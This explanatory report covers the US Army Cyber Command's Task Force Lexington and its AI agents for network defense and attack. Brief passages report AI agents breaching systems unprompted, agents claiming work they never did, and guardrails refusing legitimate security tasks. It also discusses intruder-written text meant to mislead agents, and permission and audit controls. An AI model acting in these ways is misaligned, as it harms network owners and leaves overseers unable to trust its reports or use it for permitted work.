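# Task Force Lexington: the US Army's AI agents for cyber jobs

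## What the Army announced and the background to it

Task Force Lexington is a team of about ten people inside US Army Cyber Command, the headquarters that runs and defends the Army's computer networks and attacks those of its adversaries. The team builds AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and takes steps with software tools to finish a task. The agents take on jobs that the command's cyber staff do, from writing routine reports to searching military networks for intruders. Army Cyber Command set up the task force in April 2026 and announced it four months later.

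### The announcement

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, disclosed the task force on 19 August 2026, on a panel at TechNet Augusta, an annual conference in Augusta, Georgia, where Army cyber leaders meet with industry. He had taken over the command on 3 December 2025, according to U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Chief of Staff of the Army promotes new commander as Barrett retires* (2025).

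Eubank told the audience that the group's job is to "do all things AI for the command". It develops and trains the agents and builds the harness around them, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and permissions. It trains each agent for a work role, the military's term for a defined cyber job with its own list of tasks and skills. These details come from *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), published by AFCEA, the association that organizes the conference. A lieutenant colonel due for promotion leads the team of civilians and service members, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt' in* (2026), which draws on the panel and an interview with Eubank at the conference.

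Eubank said the task force was creating agents for the roles of developer, data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst, with more to follow. The command also had an agentic red team, a group of agents that attacks the Army's own systems, with permission, to find their weak points, and 17 "agentic mission elements", small groups of agents that each carry out a mission. The task force also takes requests from anyone in the command who wants to use AI for something, such as help with situation reports. Eubank said humans were still responsible for every risk, and the command had not let any agent accept a risk by itself.

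The two accounts of the August remarks differ slightly on what the number 17 covers. DefenseScoop reports that the command is employing "17 agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements", which could mean 17 in total. AFCEA lists the cyber protection elements in addition to the 17, which would make the total higher, but nobody has given that figure. Both articles paraphrase Eubank here, so neither provides the exact words that might resolve the difference.

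Eubank discussed the agents again on 12 October 2026, at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army in Washington. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command had moved from a handful of roles to mapping an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including agents for analytic support and network analysis. "Mapping" could mean that the command has worked out which agents a full team would need, or that it has built them all. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, a summary of DefenseScoop's coverage, reports Eubank as saying that the task force built the first roles, trained the agents and had them operate in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. Humans then let them into the Army's part of the real network "over time". This suggests that agents are working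 in at least some roles, but it doesn't show that a complete team is in operation.

### Army Cyber Command and the network it defends

Eubank describes the command's business as operating, securing, defending and attacking. U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022) gives Army Cyber Command a similar list of tasks: building and running Army networks, defending Army and friendly networks, data and weapons systems, conducting influence operations, and carrying out cyber and electronic attacks on adversaries. Reports of Eubank's talks mention agents in all of these areas except influence operations.

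The Army activated the command in 2010 and based it at Fort Gordon, Georgia. In November 2022 it had more than 16,500 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. Two of its units are most relevant to this report. The Network Enterprise Technology Command operates and defends the Army's global network each day, according to the U.S. Army's *NETCOM showcases capabilities at TechNet Augusta 2026* (2026). The Cyber Protection Brigade contains the teams that look for intruders.

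Army Cyber Command is the Army component of US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters that draws its forces from all the military services. In 2022 it contributed 42 teams to the joint Cyber Mission Force. Broadly, the services recruit people and supply teams, while the joint commander has wide authority over the resulting force. A reform called CYBERCOM 2.0, which the Department of War has outlined for Congress, also gives the joint commander more influence over careers and advanced training. Task Force Lexington sits on the Army's side of this arrangement, although it shares some of its tools with other military cyber organizations. It is a very small part of the military's cyber workforce. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, counted almost 440 military cyber organizations with about 61,000 military and civilian personnel.

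The agents search the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN), which some sources now call the Department of War Information Network. It is a federation of more than 15,000 classified and unclassified networks and cloud environments, according to the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), the part of US Cyber Command that leads the defense of the whole DODIN. According to an older official page, JFHQ-DODIN's *What is the DODIN*, 45 commands, services and agencies manage parts of the network, which connects devices including cell phones, laptops and weapon systems.

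The network has about 3 million users, 4 million computers and 145,000 mobile devices, according to an undated AFCEA article. The article also cites Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, a former commander of the network's defense headquarters, as saying that the network's backbone averages 798 million cybersecurity incidents a day. That figure presumably includes every automated probe that a firewall blocks, since no staff could investigate so many events one by one. Even so, it helps explain why commanders want software to do some of the investigating.

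The Army runs only its own part of the DODIN. DefenseScoop reported in August that the agents search "the DODIN", which sounds like the entire federation of networks, but MeriTalk puts them on the Army's portion. MeriTalk's account fits better with who controls each part. U.S. Army doctrine on cyberspace operations warns that a commander who cannot reach or trust the network's data risks lives, critical resources and the mission.

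### Cyber Protection Teams and mission elements

A Cyber Protection Team finds and removes intruders on networks that somebody else runs. Local administrators keep a network working and fix its known weaknesses, while the team comes for a short time, with a particular adversary in mind, to look for what the automatic alarms have missed. This is called threat hunting. Gen. Paul Nakasone, who led Army Cyber Command in 2017, described the intruder as someone "that does not want to be found in our network".

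The fullest public description of such a team, C4ISRNET's *A peek inside Army cyber protection teams*, dates from that year. In it, an Army team leader says the team has 39 people in four sections: a headquarters section for administration and some of the planning, two mission elements, and a support element. The elements have the same mix of people and equipment, so the team can swap them or send them on separate missions. The team brings its own servers, software and sensors. It does not take over the network it visits, and it has to go through the local defenders to get anything changed. It also has to ask them what counts as normal on an unfamiliar network.

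In an exercise in Nebraska in early 2026, the 179th Cyber Protection Team trained to defend the systems that support deployment planning, aviation and logistics, and medical facilities, according to *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026).

An "agentic" mission element is, by analogy, a group of agents that does the work of one of these smaller groups. The Army's Cyber Protection Brigade had 20 teams in 2017, according to Defense Daily's *Army Cyber Protection Teams Building Defense Operations With Mobile Kits*. At two mission elements per team, that makes 40. Seventeen agentic elements would be a large addition if each could do as much as a human element. But Eubank has not said how many agents make up an element or how much of a human element's work it covers, so the number is a poor measure of capacity. If AFCEA's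 version of the August remarks is right, and the 17 are separate from the cyber protection elements, some of them may not belong to protection teams.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot and an alarm

Suppose a laptop in a supply office logs in at three in the morning to a server it has never used before. An automatic alarm compares the login with a rule or a statistical model of normal behavior and puts a warning on an analyst's screen, but does nothing more. A chatbot responds only when the analyst pastes in the login record and asks what it might mean. The analyst then decides what to do next.

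An agent starts from a goal, such as finding out whether an intruder has taken over the laptop. It might search the past month's login records, find that the same account appeared on two other machines, list the programs running on those machines, compare an unfamiliar file with known malware, and write up the result. The model picks each step after reading the result of the last one, so nobody has to plan the sequence in advance. The harness carries out each step if the agent's permissions allow it.

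Military cyber units use all three kinds of tool. In the 179th team's exercise in Nebraska, soldiers used Google's Gemini much like a chatbot, to organize data and help draft defense plans, and checked everything it produced. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said after a wargame with technology executives that the Army was "fantastic at leveraging AI for detection" and now needed agents that could respond. In MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*, Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programs at the Defense Information Systems Agency, similarly distinguishes fixed, rule-based automation from AI that can adapt to new threats.

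Agents on the agentic red team can also take actions themselves, unlike GHOSTCREW, an older tool of the command's. GHOSTCREW predicts attack paths and recommends actions to human red-team members, who then carry them out, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*.

An agent can act only as independently as its tools and permissions allow. An agent with permission only to read records can investigate a laptop but cannot change anything on it. With a tool for disconnecting machines, the same agent could stop an intruder within seconds, or cut off a clinic by mistake. The command can also require a person to approve each action first. Press coverage of "autonomous agents" often confuses whether a program is an agent with how much it may do alone.

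### The four roles named in August

Eubank named the four roles without defining them, at least in the published accounts. In ordinary US military usage they mean roughly the following:

- A developer writes and maintains the software that cyber teams use.
- A data engineer collects records from many systems and puts them into a form that analysts can search.
- A host analyst examines individual computers ("hosts") for traces of an intruder, such as unfamiliar programs or altered files.
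- An exploitation analyst studies a target's network to find ways into it and information worth collecting there.

The exploitation analyst's job belongs mainly to intelligence and attack, while the other three jobs could all serve a purely defensive team. Its inclusion fits Eubank's statement that the command applies agents to both attacking and defending networks. However, no published account describes an agent taking part in an operation against a foreign network.

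The network analyst, added to the list in October, complements the host analyst. It examines traffic between computers, where an intruder may leave signs even after removing traces from the computers themselves.

### What is on the public record

Almost everything known about Task Force Lexington comes from Eubank. The record consists of his panel appearance in August, his interview with DefenseScoop at the same conference, an Army press release about the event, and the remarks in Washington in October. The release is hard to find, but Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* (2026) quotes parts of it, which largely repeat what Eubank said on stage.

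Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, and MeriTalk both quote Eubank on watching agents "learn and grow" in nearly identical sentences, so they evidently report the same talk. The August articles likewise draw on a shared panel. These articles are good evidence of what the general said, and comparing them is useful where they differ, as over the 17 mission elements, but they do not independently show that the agents work as he described.

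A search for the task force's name finds only press coverage, none of which cites a technical paper, a budget line or a test report. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many agents exist, which models they run on or how often they make mistakes. This lack of documentation is not very surprising, since the team is a few months old and works on military networks, some of them classified.

Project Griffin, a separate Army effort to buy AI agents that respond to attacks on its networks, is better documented. Its solicitation documents describe a central decision-making component, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, and the Army received more than 100 submissions from companies before choosing two, according to MeriTalk. The two efforts are easy to confuse because Pugh and Eubank discussed both on the same panel in October. The Griffin documents cover what the Army wants companies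 to supply, not the agents that Task Force Lexington builds for itself.

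## Why the command formed the task force

Eubank has said the command is building agents because attackers who use AI move faster than human defenders can respond, and because the command needs to do more work than its human staff can manage. He told DefenseScoop in August that creating and training agents was "the fastest, easiest, smartest, best way to augment the workforce".

These reasons call for different kinds of agent. An agent that drafts reports or sorts login records eases a staff shortage even if a person checks everything it produces, but that check adds delay when the problem is speed. Eubank has stressed each reason at different times. In April he told reporters that "it's not just about augmenting the human", and that the Army would be further behind than it believed if it stopped there, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. In October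 he presented the agents as a way to strengthen the workforce. MeriTalk reported that all their work still had a human in the loop, meaning that a person checked it before it went ahead. So for now, the agents fit the staffing argument better than the speed argument.

### The speed of attacks

Defenders fix a known software flaw by installing a patch, a corrected piece of code. On a large network this can take days or weeks, because administrators have to find the affected computers, test the patch and schedule its installation. An attacker needs only one unpatched computer. AI tools that quickly find flaws and write attacks leave administrators less time to patch. Eubank concluded in Breaking Defense that telling somebody to "patch faster" was "just unrealistic".

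At a conference in August, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's chief information officer, argued that people still set the pace of the Army's network defense while its adversaries worked at "machine speed", according to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. Eubank said at the same conference that the network's defense was already "moving at machine speed", Southwest Ledger reported. Both statements could be true if software raises an alert in seconds but people take hours to decide how to respond.

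Events in 2026 support the claim that AI can break into defended systems with little human help. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, two models with strong hacking skills. Eubank said that month that "what we thought was probably 12-to-18 months out has arrived today". Later in the year, AI agents that nobody had told to attack anything breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke into Australian government computers, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). These breaches cannot have prompted the task force, which the command had already formed, but they make the command's concern more credible.

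Senator Mark Warner reportedly told The Economist that a new Anthropic model had broken into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours. Warner was relaying what he had heard from Gen. Joshua Rudd, who heads both that agency and US Cyber Command. The claim is hard to check because it comes from a retelling in a Russian news article, Profile.ru's *Серия суицидов произошла в Киберкомандовании США*. Its significance would also depend on whether the model began outside those systems or already had some access to them.

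Army leaders have not published a direct test of their argument, which would compare how long AI-aided intruders take to do damage on Army networks with how long defenders take to stop them. Experts also disagree about which side benefits more from AI. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, acknowledged a "difference of opinion" on this in Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need 'dedicated funding' for AI, top official says*, though he thinks the advantage has to go to defenders.

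There is some evidence that AI speeds up defensive work. In 2025 the command used AI tools to find hidden channels through which an intruder controlled machines. The U.S. Army said this took minutes and would have taken days by older methods. But faster analysis doesn't clarify what defenders are trying to learn or why. Nesburg, who has worked in intelligence and cyber operations for nearly a decade and studies AI agents for cyber defense at Carnegie Mellon University, says this lack of clarity causes most of the friction in defense.

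### The wargame of 27 April 2026

The Army explored the speed problem with industry in a half-day exercise at the Pentagon called AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 (AI TTX 2.0). Pugh's office hosted it, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organization, designed and moderated it. US Cyber Command, Army Cyber Command and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point also took part, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

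The scenario was set in 2027. A crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against US military networks. The adversary was using AI to launch repeated waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses. In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh later described it as thousands of autonomous attacks at once.

Senior executives from 14 companies attended. Officials named 12 of the companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the other two asked to stay anonymous. The organizers asked how to build agents that improve defense across the Army's networks, and how to cope with the weaknesses caused by old equipment and incompatible systems. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, and officers and officials then asked questions, but nobody played out the war move by move.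 The group also discussed how to lure and mislead an enemy's AI agents, and which defensive tasks the Army might eventually automate completely.

Eubank wrote down 19 lessons, "and none of them are a product". He said the exercise was as much about the workforce and the structure of organizations as about technology. The biggest lesson for his command was that it had to decide how much risk to accept when it uses agents.

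The wargame's scenario assumed from the start that AI attacks would outpace human defenders, and several of the companies giving advice also sell the kind of tools under discussion. The wargame is therefore a useful record of what Army leaders were worried about, but weak evidence that the worry is justified.

Army Cyber Command formed the task force in the same month, but no published account says that the wargame led to it. If the wargame did prompt the decision, the command had only the last few days of April to set up the team. The Army says the wargame led to a separate program of rapid cyber defense projects, which includes Project Griffin. The Army also planned to try existing commercial tools in two cyber defense units, with pilots lasting 30 to 90 days.

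### The shortage of people

In November 2026 the Pentagon was short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, according to Mark Gorak, a senior official in its chief information officer's office (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). The gap had been about 25,000 in September 2025 (MeriTalk, *Senate Bill Calls for Stronger DOD Cyber Workforce Strategy*). So about one post in ten was empty on both dates, despite more than a year of recruiting.

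Both totals cover more than Army Cyber Command, and they count far more people than the staff who hunt intruders or attack foreign networks. GAO found that staffing varied widely among the military's cyber organizations. One had filled only 9 of its 27 posts, while another had 92 people for 34 posts. A department-wide shortage therefore does not show how badly any particular team needs help, or whether the empty posts match the roles the task force chose for its first agents.

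Even fully staffed teams might be too few. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd told senators that the current cyber force met its readiness standards but was "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), the military's joint cyber force reached its planned size in 2018, with 133 teams and around 6,200 people, and in 2022 the Pentagon received authority to add up to 14 more teams. The same analysis describes a June report in which a commission judged the force's structure "insufficient" and proposed a separate cyber service with about 20,000 active-duty personnel.

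Some of the pressure on staffing comes from the Pentagon's own choices. Its civilian workforce fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, and the losses included some 7,600 IT workers, according to Military Times' *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers* (2026). In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for fewer civilian positions, partly through automation. Pay has also been a strain, and the Pentagon had to postpone changes to cyber incentive pay for a year after leaders warned troops to expect cuts (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'*).

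Many people want to join. The Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Many applicants would need long training before they could hunt a skilled intruder, but the number suggests that limited hiring and training capacity is part of the problem.

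Eubank's case for agents is that the command can produce them quickly. He said the task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimicked human workflows. The Army could hardly recruit and train an analyst in that time. However, copying a workflow may cover only part of an analyst's job, and people still have to supervise the agents. The staffing figures explain why the command wants help, but they are not evidence that agents are the best way to get it.

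Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a similar argument. She said the Pentagon has to apply technology to the cyber problem and use its skilled people more effectively, according to *'We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,' Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026).

### From separate pilots to one team

The command was working on AI well before Eubank arrived. In spring 2023 his predecessor, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, told the command to find uses for AI and automation. The resulting plan was to move in stages from software that assists people to semi-autonomous agents by 2033. By August 2025 the command had about a dozen AI projects at different stages of development, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). They included the monitoring system Panoptic Junction and the red-team adviser GHOSTCREW. Other pilots helped programmers write code and staff review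 documents. The command also had a board to govern its use of AI and an informal users' group that gave soldiers and civilians access to chatbots.

The Pentagon began to push harder on 12 January 2026, when it launched its AI Acceleration Strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force and remove bureaucratic obstacles. One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop and test agents for planning and managing battles. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article by a member of the command's staff, calls the strategy a "wartime mandate" and presents NimbusAI, a tool for searching network data, as part of the response.

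In late March, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll visited Fort Gordon, where the command's science advisor, Mark Mollenkopf, briefed him on using AI to automate routine tasks and analyze large amounts of data (Wills, 2026, *Secretary of the Army sees future of cyber warfare*). The command formed the task force within weeks of the visit. No published order links the task force to the strategy, but it fit the new policy and gave a small staff full-time responsibility for work that the command had spread over many pilots.

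### How the command designed the team

The idea for the task force came from visits to the West Coast, which convinced Eubank's people that the command should have a small group work only on AI. Eubank described the people they met only as "a bunch of really smart folks", but in an earlier speech he mentioned a trip to the Pentagon's innovation hub in California. He later sent the team to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Silicon Valley office that connects the military with technology companies, to learn from industry AI engineers.

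Other parts of the command can ask the team for work such as building a group of agents for a mission. The team does the work and tracks each project's progress. It also provides its tools to outside organizations, including the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

Accounts of the team's size differ slightly. DefenseScoop reported 8 to 10 people in August, while AFCEA quoted Eubank as saying "about 10". DefenseScoop's October article put the original staff at nearly a dozen. People may have joined or left, or the speakers may have rounded differently.

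The sources differ on the leader's rank. In August Eubank called the leader a "soon-to-be O-6", meaning a lieutenant colonel about to become a colonel, but DefenseScoop's October article says a colonel led the task force from the start. The most likely explanation is that the officer had been promoted by October and the article applied the new rank to the earlier period. Soldiers also commonly address a lieutenant colonel as "colonel", which could have caused the discrepancy.

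### A central team or builders in every unit

The best argument for a central team is the Army's shortage of people who can do this work. Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, says its workforce does not yet have the skills to train, adjust and deploy models at scale, and that retraining existing staff alone does not create that expertise. ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence's CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* also reports that Roberts admitted the Army recently deployed AI in a way it later found unsuitable for the model. If every unit built its own agents, each could repeat such a mistake, and several might pay for the same tool.

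US Cyber Command made a similar choice under former commander Gen. Timothy Haugh. It placed an AI task force inside its largest operational organization so that the organization's commander could call on the experts for hard problems. Haugh wanted to move from an "opportunistic" use of AI to a systematic one, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*.

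The first argument for spreading builders among units is that building a useful agent takes knowledge of the job. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, took a team to work in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. They built an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The saving is impressive, but the figure comes from the team that built the agent, covers a single workflow, and doesn't show whether the quality of the work changed.

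The Army is also teaching officers to make agents themselves. Lt. Col. Anthony Joyce, who created an AI course at the Army's Command and General Staff College, argues that service members know what their tools need to do and can now build them, according to the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*. In another article from FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) coverage, Joseph Welch, a senior official at Army Futures Command, said some knowledge of AI would have to be "resident everywhere", but he did not expect soldiers with general training to build the Army's next data platforms.

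Welch's division of labor seems sensible for cyber agents too. A mistake in an agent's permissions could affect every network it works on, so a few specialists should build and test the harness. Soldiers in the units can better judge which reports or searches are worth automating. The task force's request system brings in some of that knowledge, but its staff of about ten could easily become a bottleneck for a command that had more than 16,500 people in 2022. Hetrick's team has tried one way around this. It built the agent with the division's cyber officers, then enlisted them to help other soldiers use it.

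## The models, software and computing power behind the agents

Eubank has not described the harnesses that the task force builds for its agents, and the command has not published their design. But most agents built on language models work in much the same way, repeating a cycle until they produce a report. That makes it possible to say where the task force's agents are likely to go wrong.

### One cycle of an agent

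When the supply-office laptop logs a login at three in the morning, the harness first assembles a block of text for the model: the agent's role, the question to answer, a description of each tool, and the login record that set off the alarm. The model has no other information about the case. If a sensor has stopped sending records, the gap can look like a quiet night on the network. Too much data is also a problem, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and the harness has to leave some out.

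The Army keeps much of its data for this kind of work in Gabriel Nimbus, the platform that NimbusAI searches. Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform for the command, told Garrett that the hard part had been making sense of so much data fast enough. No source shows whether the task force's agents use either system.

The model responds with a request for one step, such as a search for every login by the same account in the past month. It may get the account's name wrong, call a tool that does not exist, or follow a mistaken theory. Even small error rates add up over a long investigation. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 8%. These figures are too pessimistic for simple slips, such as a failed search, because agents often detect them and try again. They are more realistic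 for an early wrong assumption that no later result contradicts.

The harness, which is mostly ordinary software, compares the request with the agent's permissions, then runs the tool, refuses, or waits for a person to approve. If the permissions are too tight, the agent cannot finish the job. A simple check can also miss the effect of a command, since the same command might disconnect a spare laptop or a clinic's main server. Eubank prefers tight permissions, and said the agents work in a "tight framework" and are "only allowed to do so much", according to The Vanguard USA.

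Under Project Griffin, the Army's separate effort to buy agents, administrators must be able to set how confident the system has to be before it responds, stop pending actions within seconds, and undo commands, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. The commands range from temporary firewall blocks to patching. An undo function can lift a firewall block, but it can't reverse harm the block has already caused, such as a hospital going hours without its records.

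Next, the tool's output goes into the text that the model reads, and the cycle starts again. An empty result is easy to misread. "No logins found" could mean that the account was inactive or that the search covered the wrong week. The output may also contain text that an intruder wrote to mislead the agent.

The cycle ends when the model writes a report instead of calling another tool, or when the agent reaches its time or token limit. Some agents stop too early, and others repeat the same search until they reach the limit. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a related failure. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, then stalled. The testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next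 step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

The final report can also describe work that the agent never did. An employee complained that the Army's general AI tools occasionally did this, according to Boing Boing's summary of a Wired story. A supervisor can catch these false claims by checking a log of every tool the harness ran, and Griffin's solicitation requires a "complete and automated audit trail". The log cannot show whether the agent drew the right conclusion from what it found.

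### Why the command avoided frontier models

Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones sold by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He wanted to show that his team could do the work without the larger companies. He was also concerned about a lack of AI governance and the cost of tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for using a model. Without governance, he said, "we're going to price ourselves out of business", DefenseScoop reported.

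That remark suggests that by governance he partly meant control over spending, which the Army had just had trouble with. In May 2026 it offered staff unlimited tokens for general AI tools, but by mid-June it had used up the supply and had to bring back limits, according to TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*.

Governance could also mean rules for testing and overseeing models. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders a Pentagon team to write such rules, according to the advocacy group ARI. They would presumably apply to any model the task force uses, including those from outside the big vendors.

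Nobody has said publicly which models the agents run on. DefenseScoop reports that industry still supports the work, but does not identify the companies or what they supply. The team may be running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on military computers. That would fit Eubank's reasons and would make a model easier to adjust after mistakes. The team could also be renting smaller commercial models, or using different models for different jobs.

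US Cyber Command has taken a more flexible approach. Its chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, described infrastructure that lets operators switch models regardless of the vendor or country of origin (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). A harness makes this practical because the model is one replaceable part of it. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes how Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, ran eight models one at a time in the same harness. The models had no internet access, and their tools could only read code and write test scripts. If the task force's harness works like this, the command could reverse its decision fairly easily, although it would have to test each agent again with the new model.

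### What an open-weight model would offer

An agent on a military network handles sensitive material, such as network maps and lists of unpatched computers. When an organization runs an open-weight model on its own computers, none of that material goes to the model's developer. This is an advantage over an ordinary commercial service, but it isn't unique to open-weight models. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*.

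Control over the model itself is a better argument. A vendor can change or withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot alter a copy the Army has downloaded. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how disruptive losing a vendor can be. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off the company's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

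Frontier models may also refuse legitimate security work. Pedhapati and colleagues complain that hidden guardrails quietly stop a model from working for a task, so an older version sometimes does better than a new one. An agent that hunts intruders has to examine malicious code and reason about attacks, so it could easily trigger such guardrails.

The main drawback of open-weight models is that they are less capable. On 3 December 2026 the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on a general index of AI ability, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a public frontier model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

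These scores cover general ability. AISI's hacking tests from the summer of 2026 are closer to the command's work. In those tests, the best open-weight models were 4 months behind the frontier on short tasks and 7 months behind on long simulated attacks, which are more like an agent's job. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests measured attacking, so the results are a better guide to the red team's agents than to those that look for intruders.

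A lag of several months can matter a great deal when the most capable models improve suddenly. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest gains in hacking ability it had seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its results did not predict when open-weight models would catch up with those two. National Security Agency officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agency kept using the model despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic.

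The lag may hardly matter for routine work. An agent that drafts situation reports needs to be reliable and cheap, and a model from early 2026 could probably do the job. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation. Closed models keep their lead in reasoning, finding details in long texts, and complex agent tasks, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Threat hunting needs all three. Using cheap models for paperwork and the strongest available model for difficult hunts seems more sensible than banning frontier models from every job.

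### The problem with Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and names DeepSeek in particular, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban also covers contractors, but the secretary can waive it case by case for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Novotny said operators might want a "made-in-China model", but they would presumably need a waiver to use one.

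Running a Chinese model on isolated military computers would stop it from sending data to China, but the model could still have a hidden flaw that is hard to find by testing, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances.

American agencies also object to how Chinese companies build their models. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's civilian cyber defense agency accused six companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models, CyberScoop reported. The six include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2. Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

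The relevant lag for Army Cyber Command is probably Ergo's six months rather than Kimi's three. Amazon did not release Ergo's weights until 1 December, so it cannot have powered the agents Eubank described in August and October. If those agents ran on American open-weight models, the models were presumably weaker than Ergo.

### What the tokens might cost

An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because the model usually rereads the whole record of the case at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and 100,000 at the fiftieth. Over 50 steps that comes to about 2.55 million tokens, although the final record is only 100,000 tokens long. Providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed.

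The command has not published its token use, so this example assumes that each of the 17 agentic mission elements carries out 20 investigations every day of the year, for a total of 340 a day. It also assumes that a short investigation uses 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI set for one attempt at a short hacking task, and that a very long one uses 100 million, the limit for AISI's simulated network attacks. The prices also come from AISI's tests because they reflect how agents actually use tokens.

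| Model | Price per 100 million tokens | Yearly cost, short investigations | Yearly cost, very long investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $264,000 | $10.5 million |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $143,000 | $5.7 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $3,700 | $148,000 |

These prices are from mid-2026, and newer frontier models may cost more. The two open-weight models are Chinese, so they only illustrate the price difference. DeepSeek's price is especially misleading for the Army, which could not legally send its data to DeepSeek's servers and would have to pay for its own computers to run the model. DeepSeek's model also did much worse than the other two in the simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 is a fairer comparison, and it cuts the bill by a little under half.

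The short investigations would use 850 million tokens a day, which is already a lot for agents built by a team of ten. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reported 894 million tokens a day in "agentic workflows" during the 38-day war with Iran. The very long investigations would use 34 billion a day, more than the roughly 20 billion that the whole department used during the war, according to Washington Technology (2026). The last column of the table is therefore better read as a ceiling than as a forecast. Stanley's number is lower than the department's total probably because it covers only part of the department's AI use.

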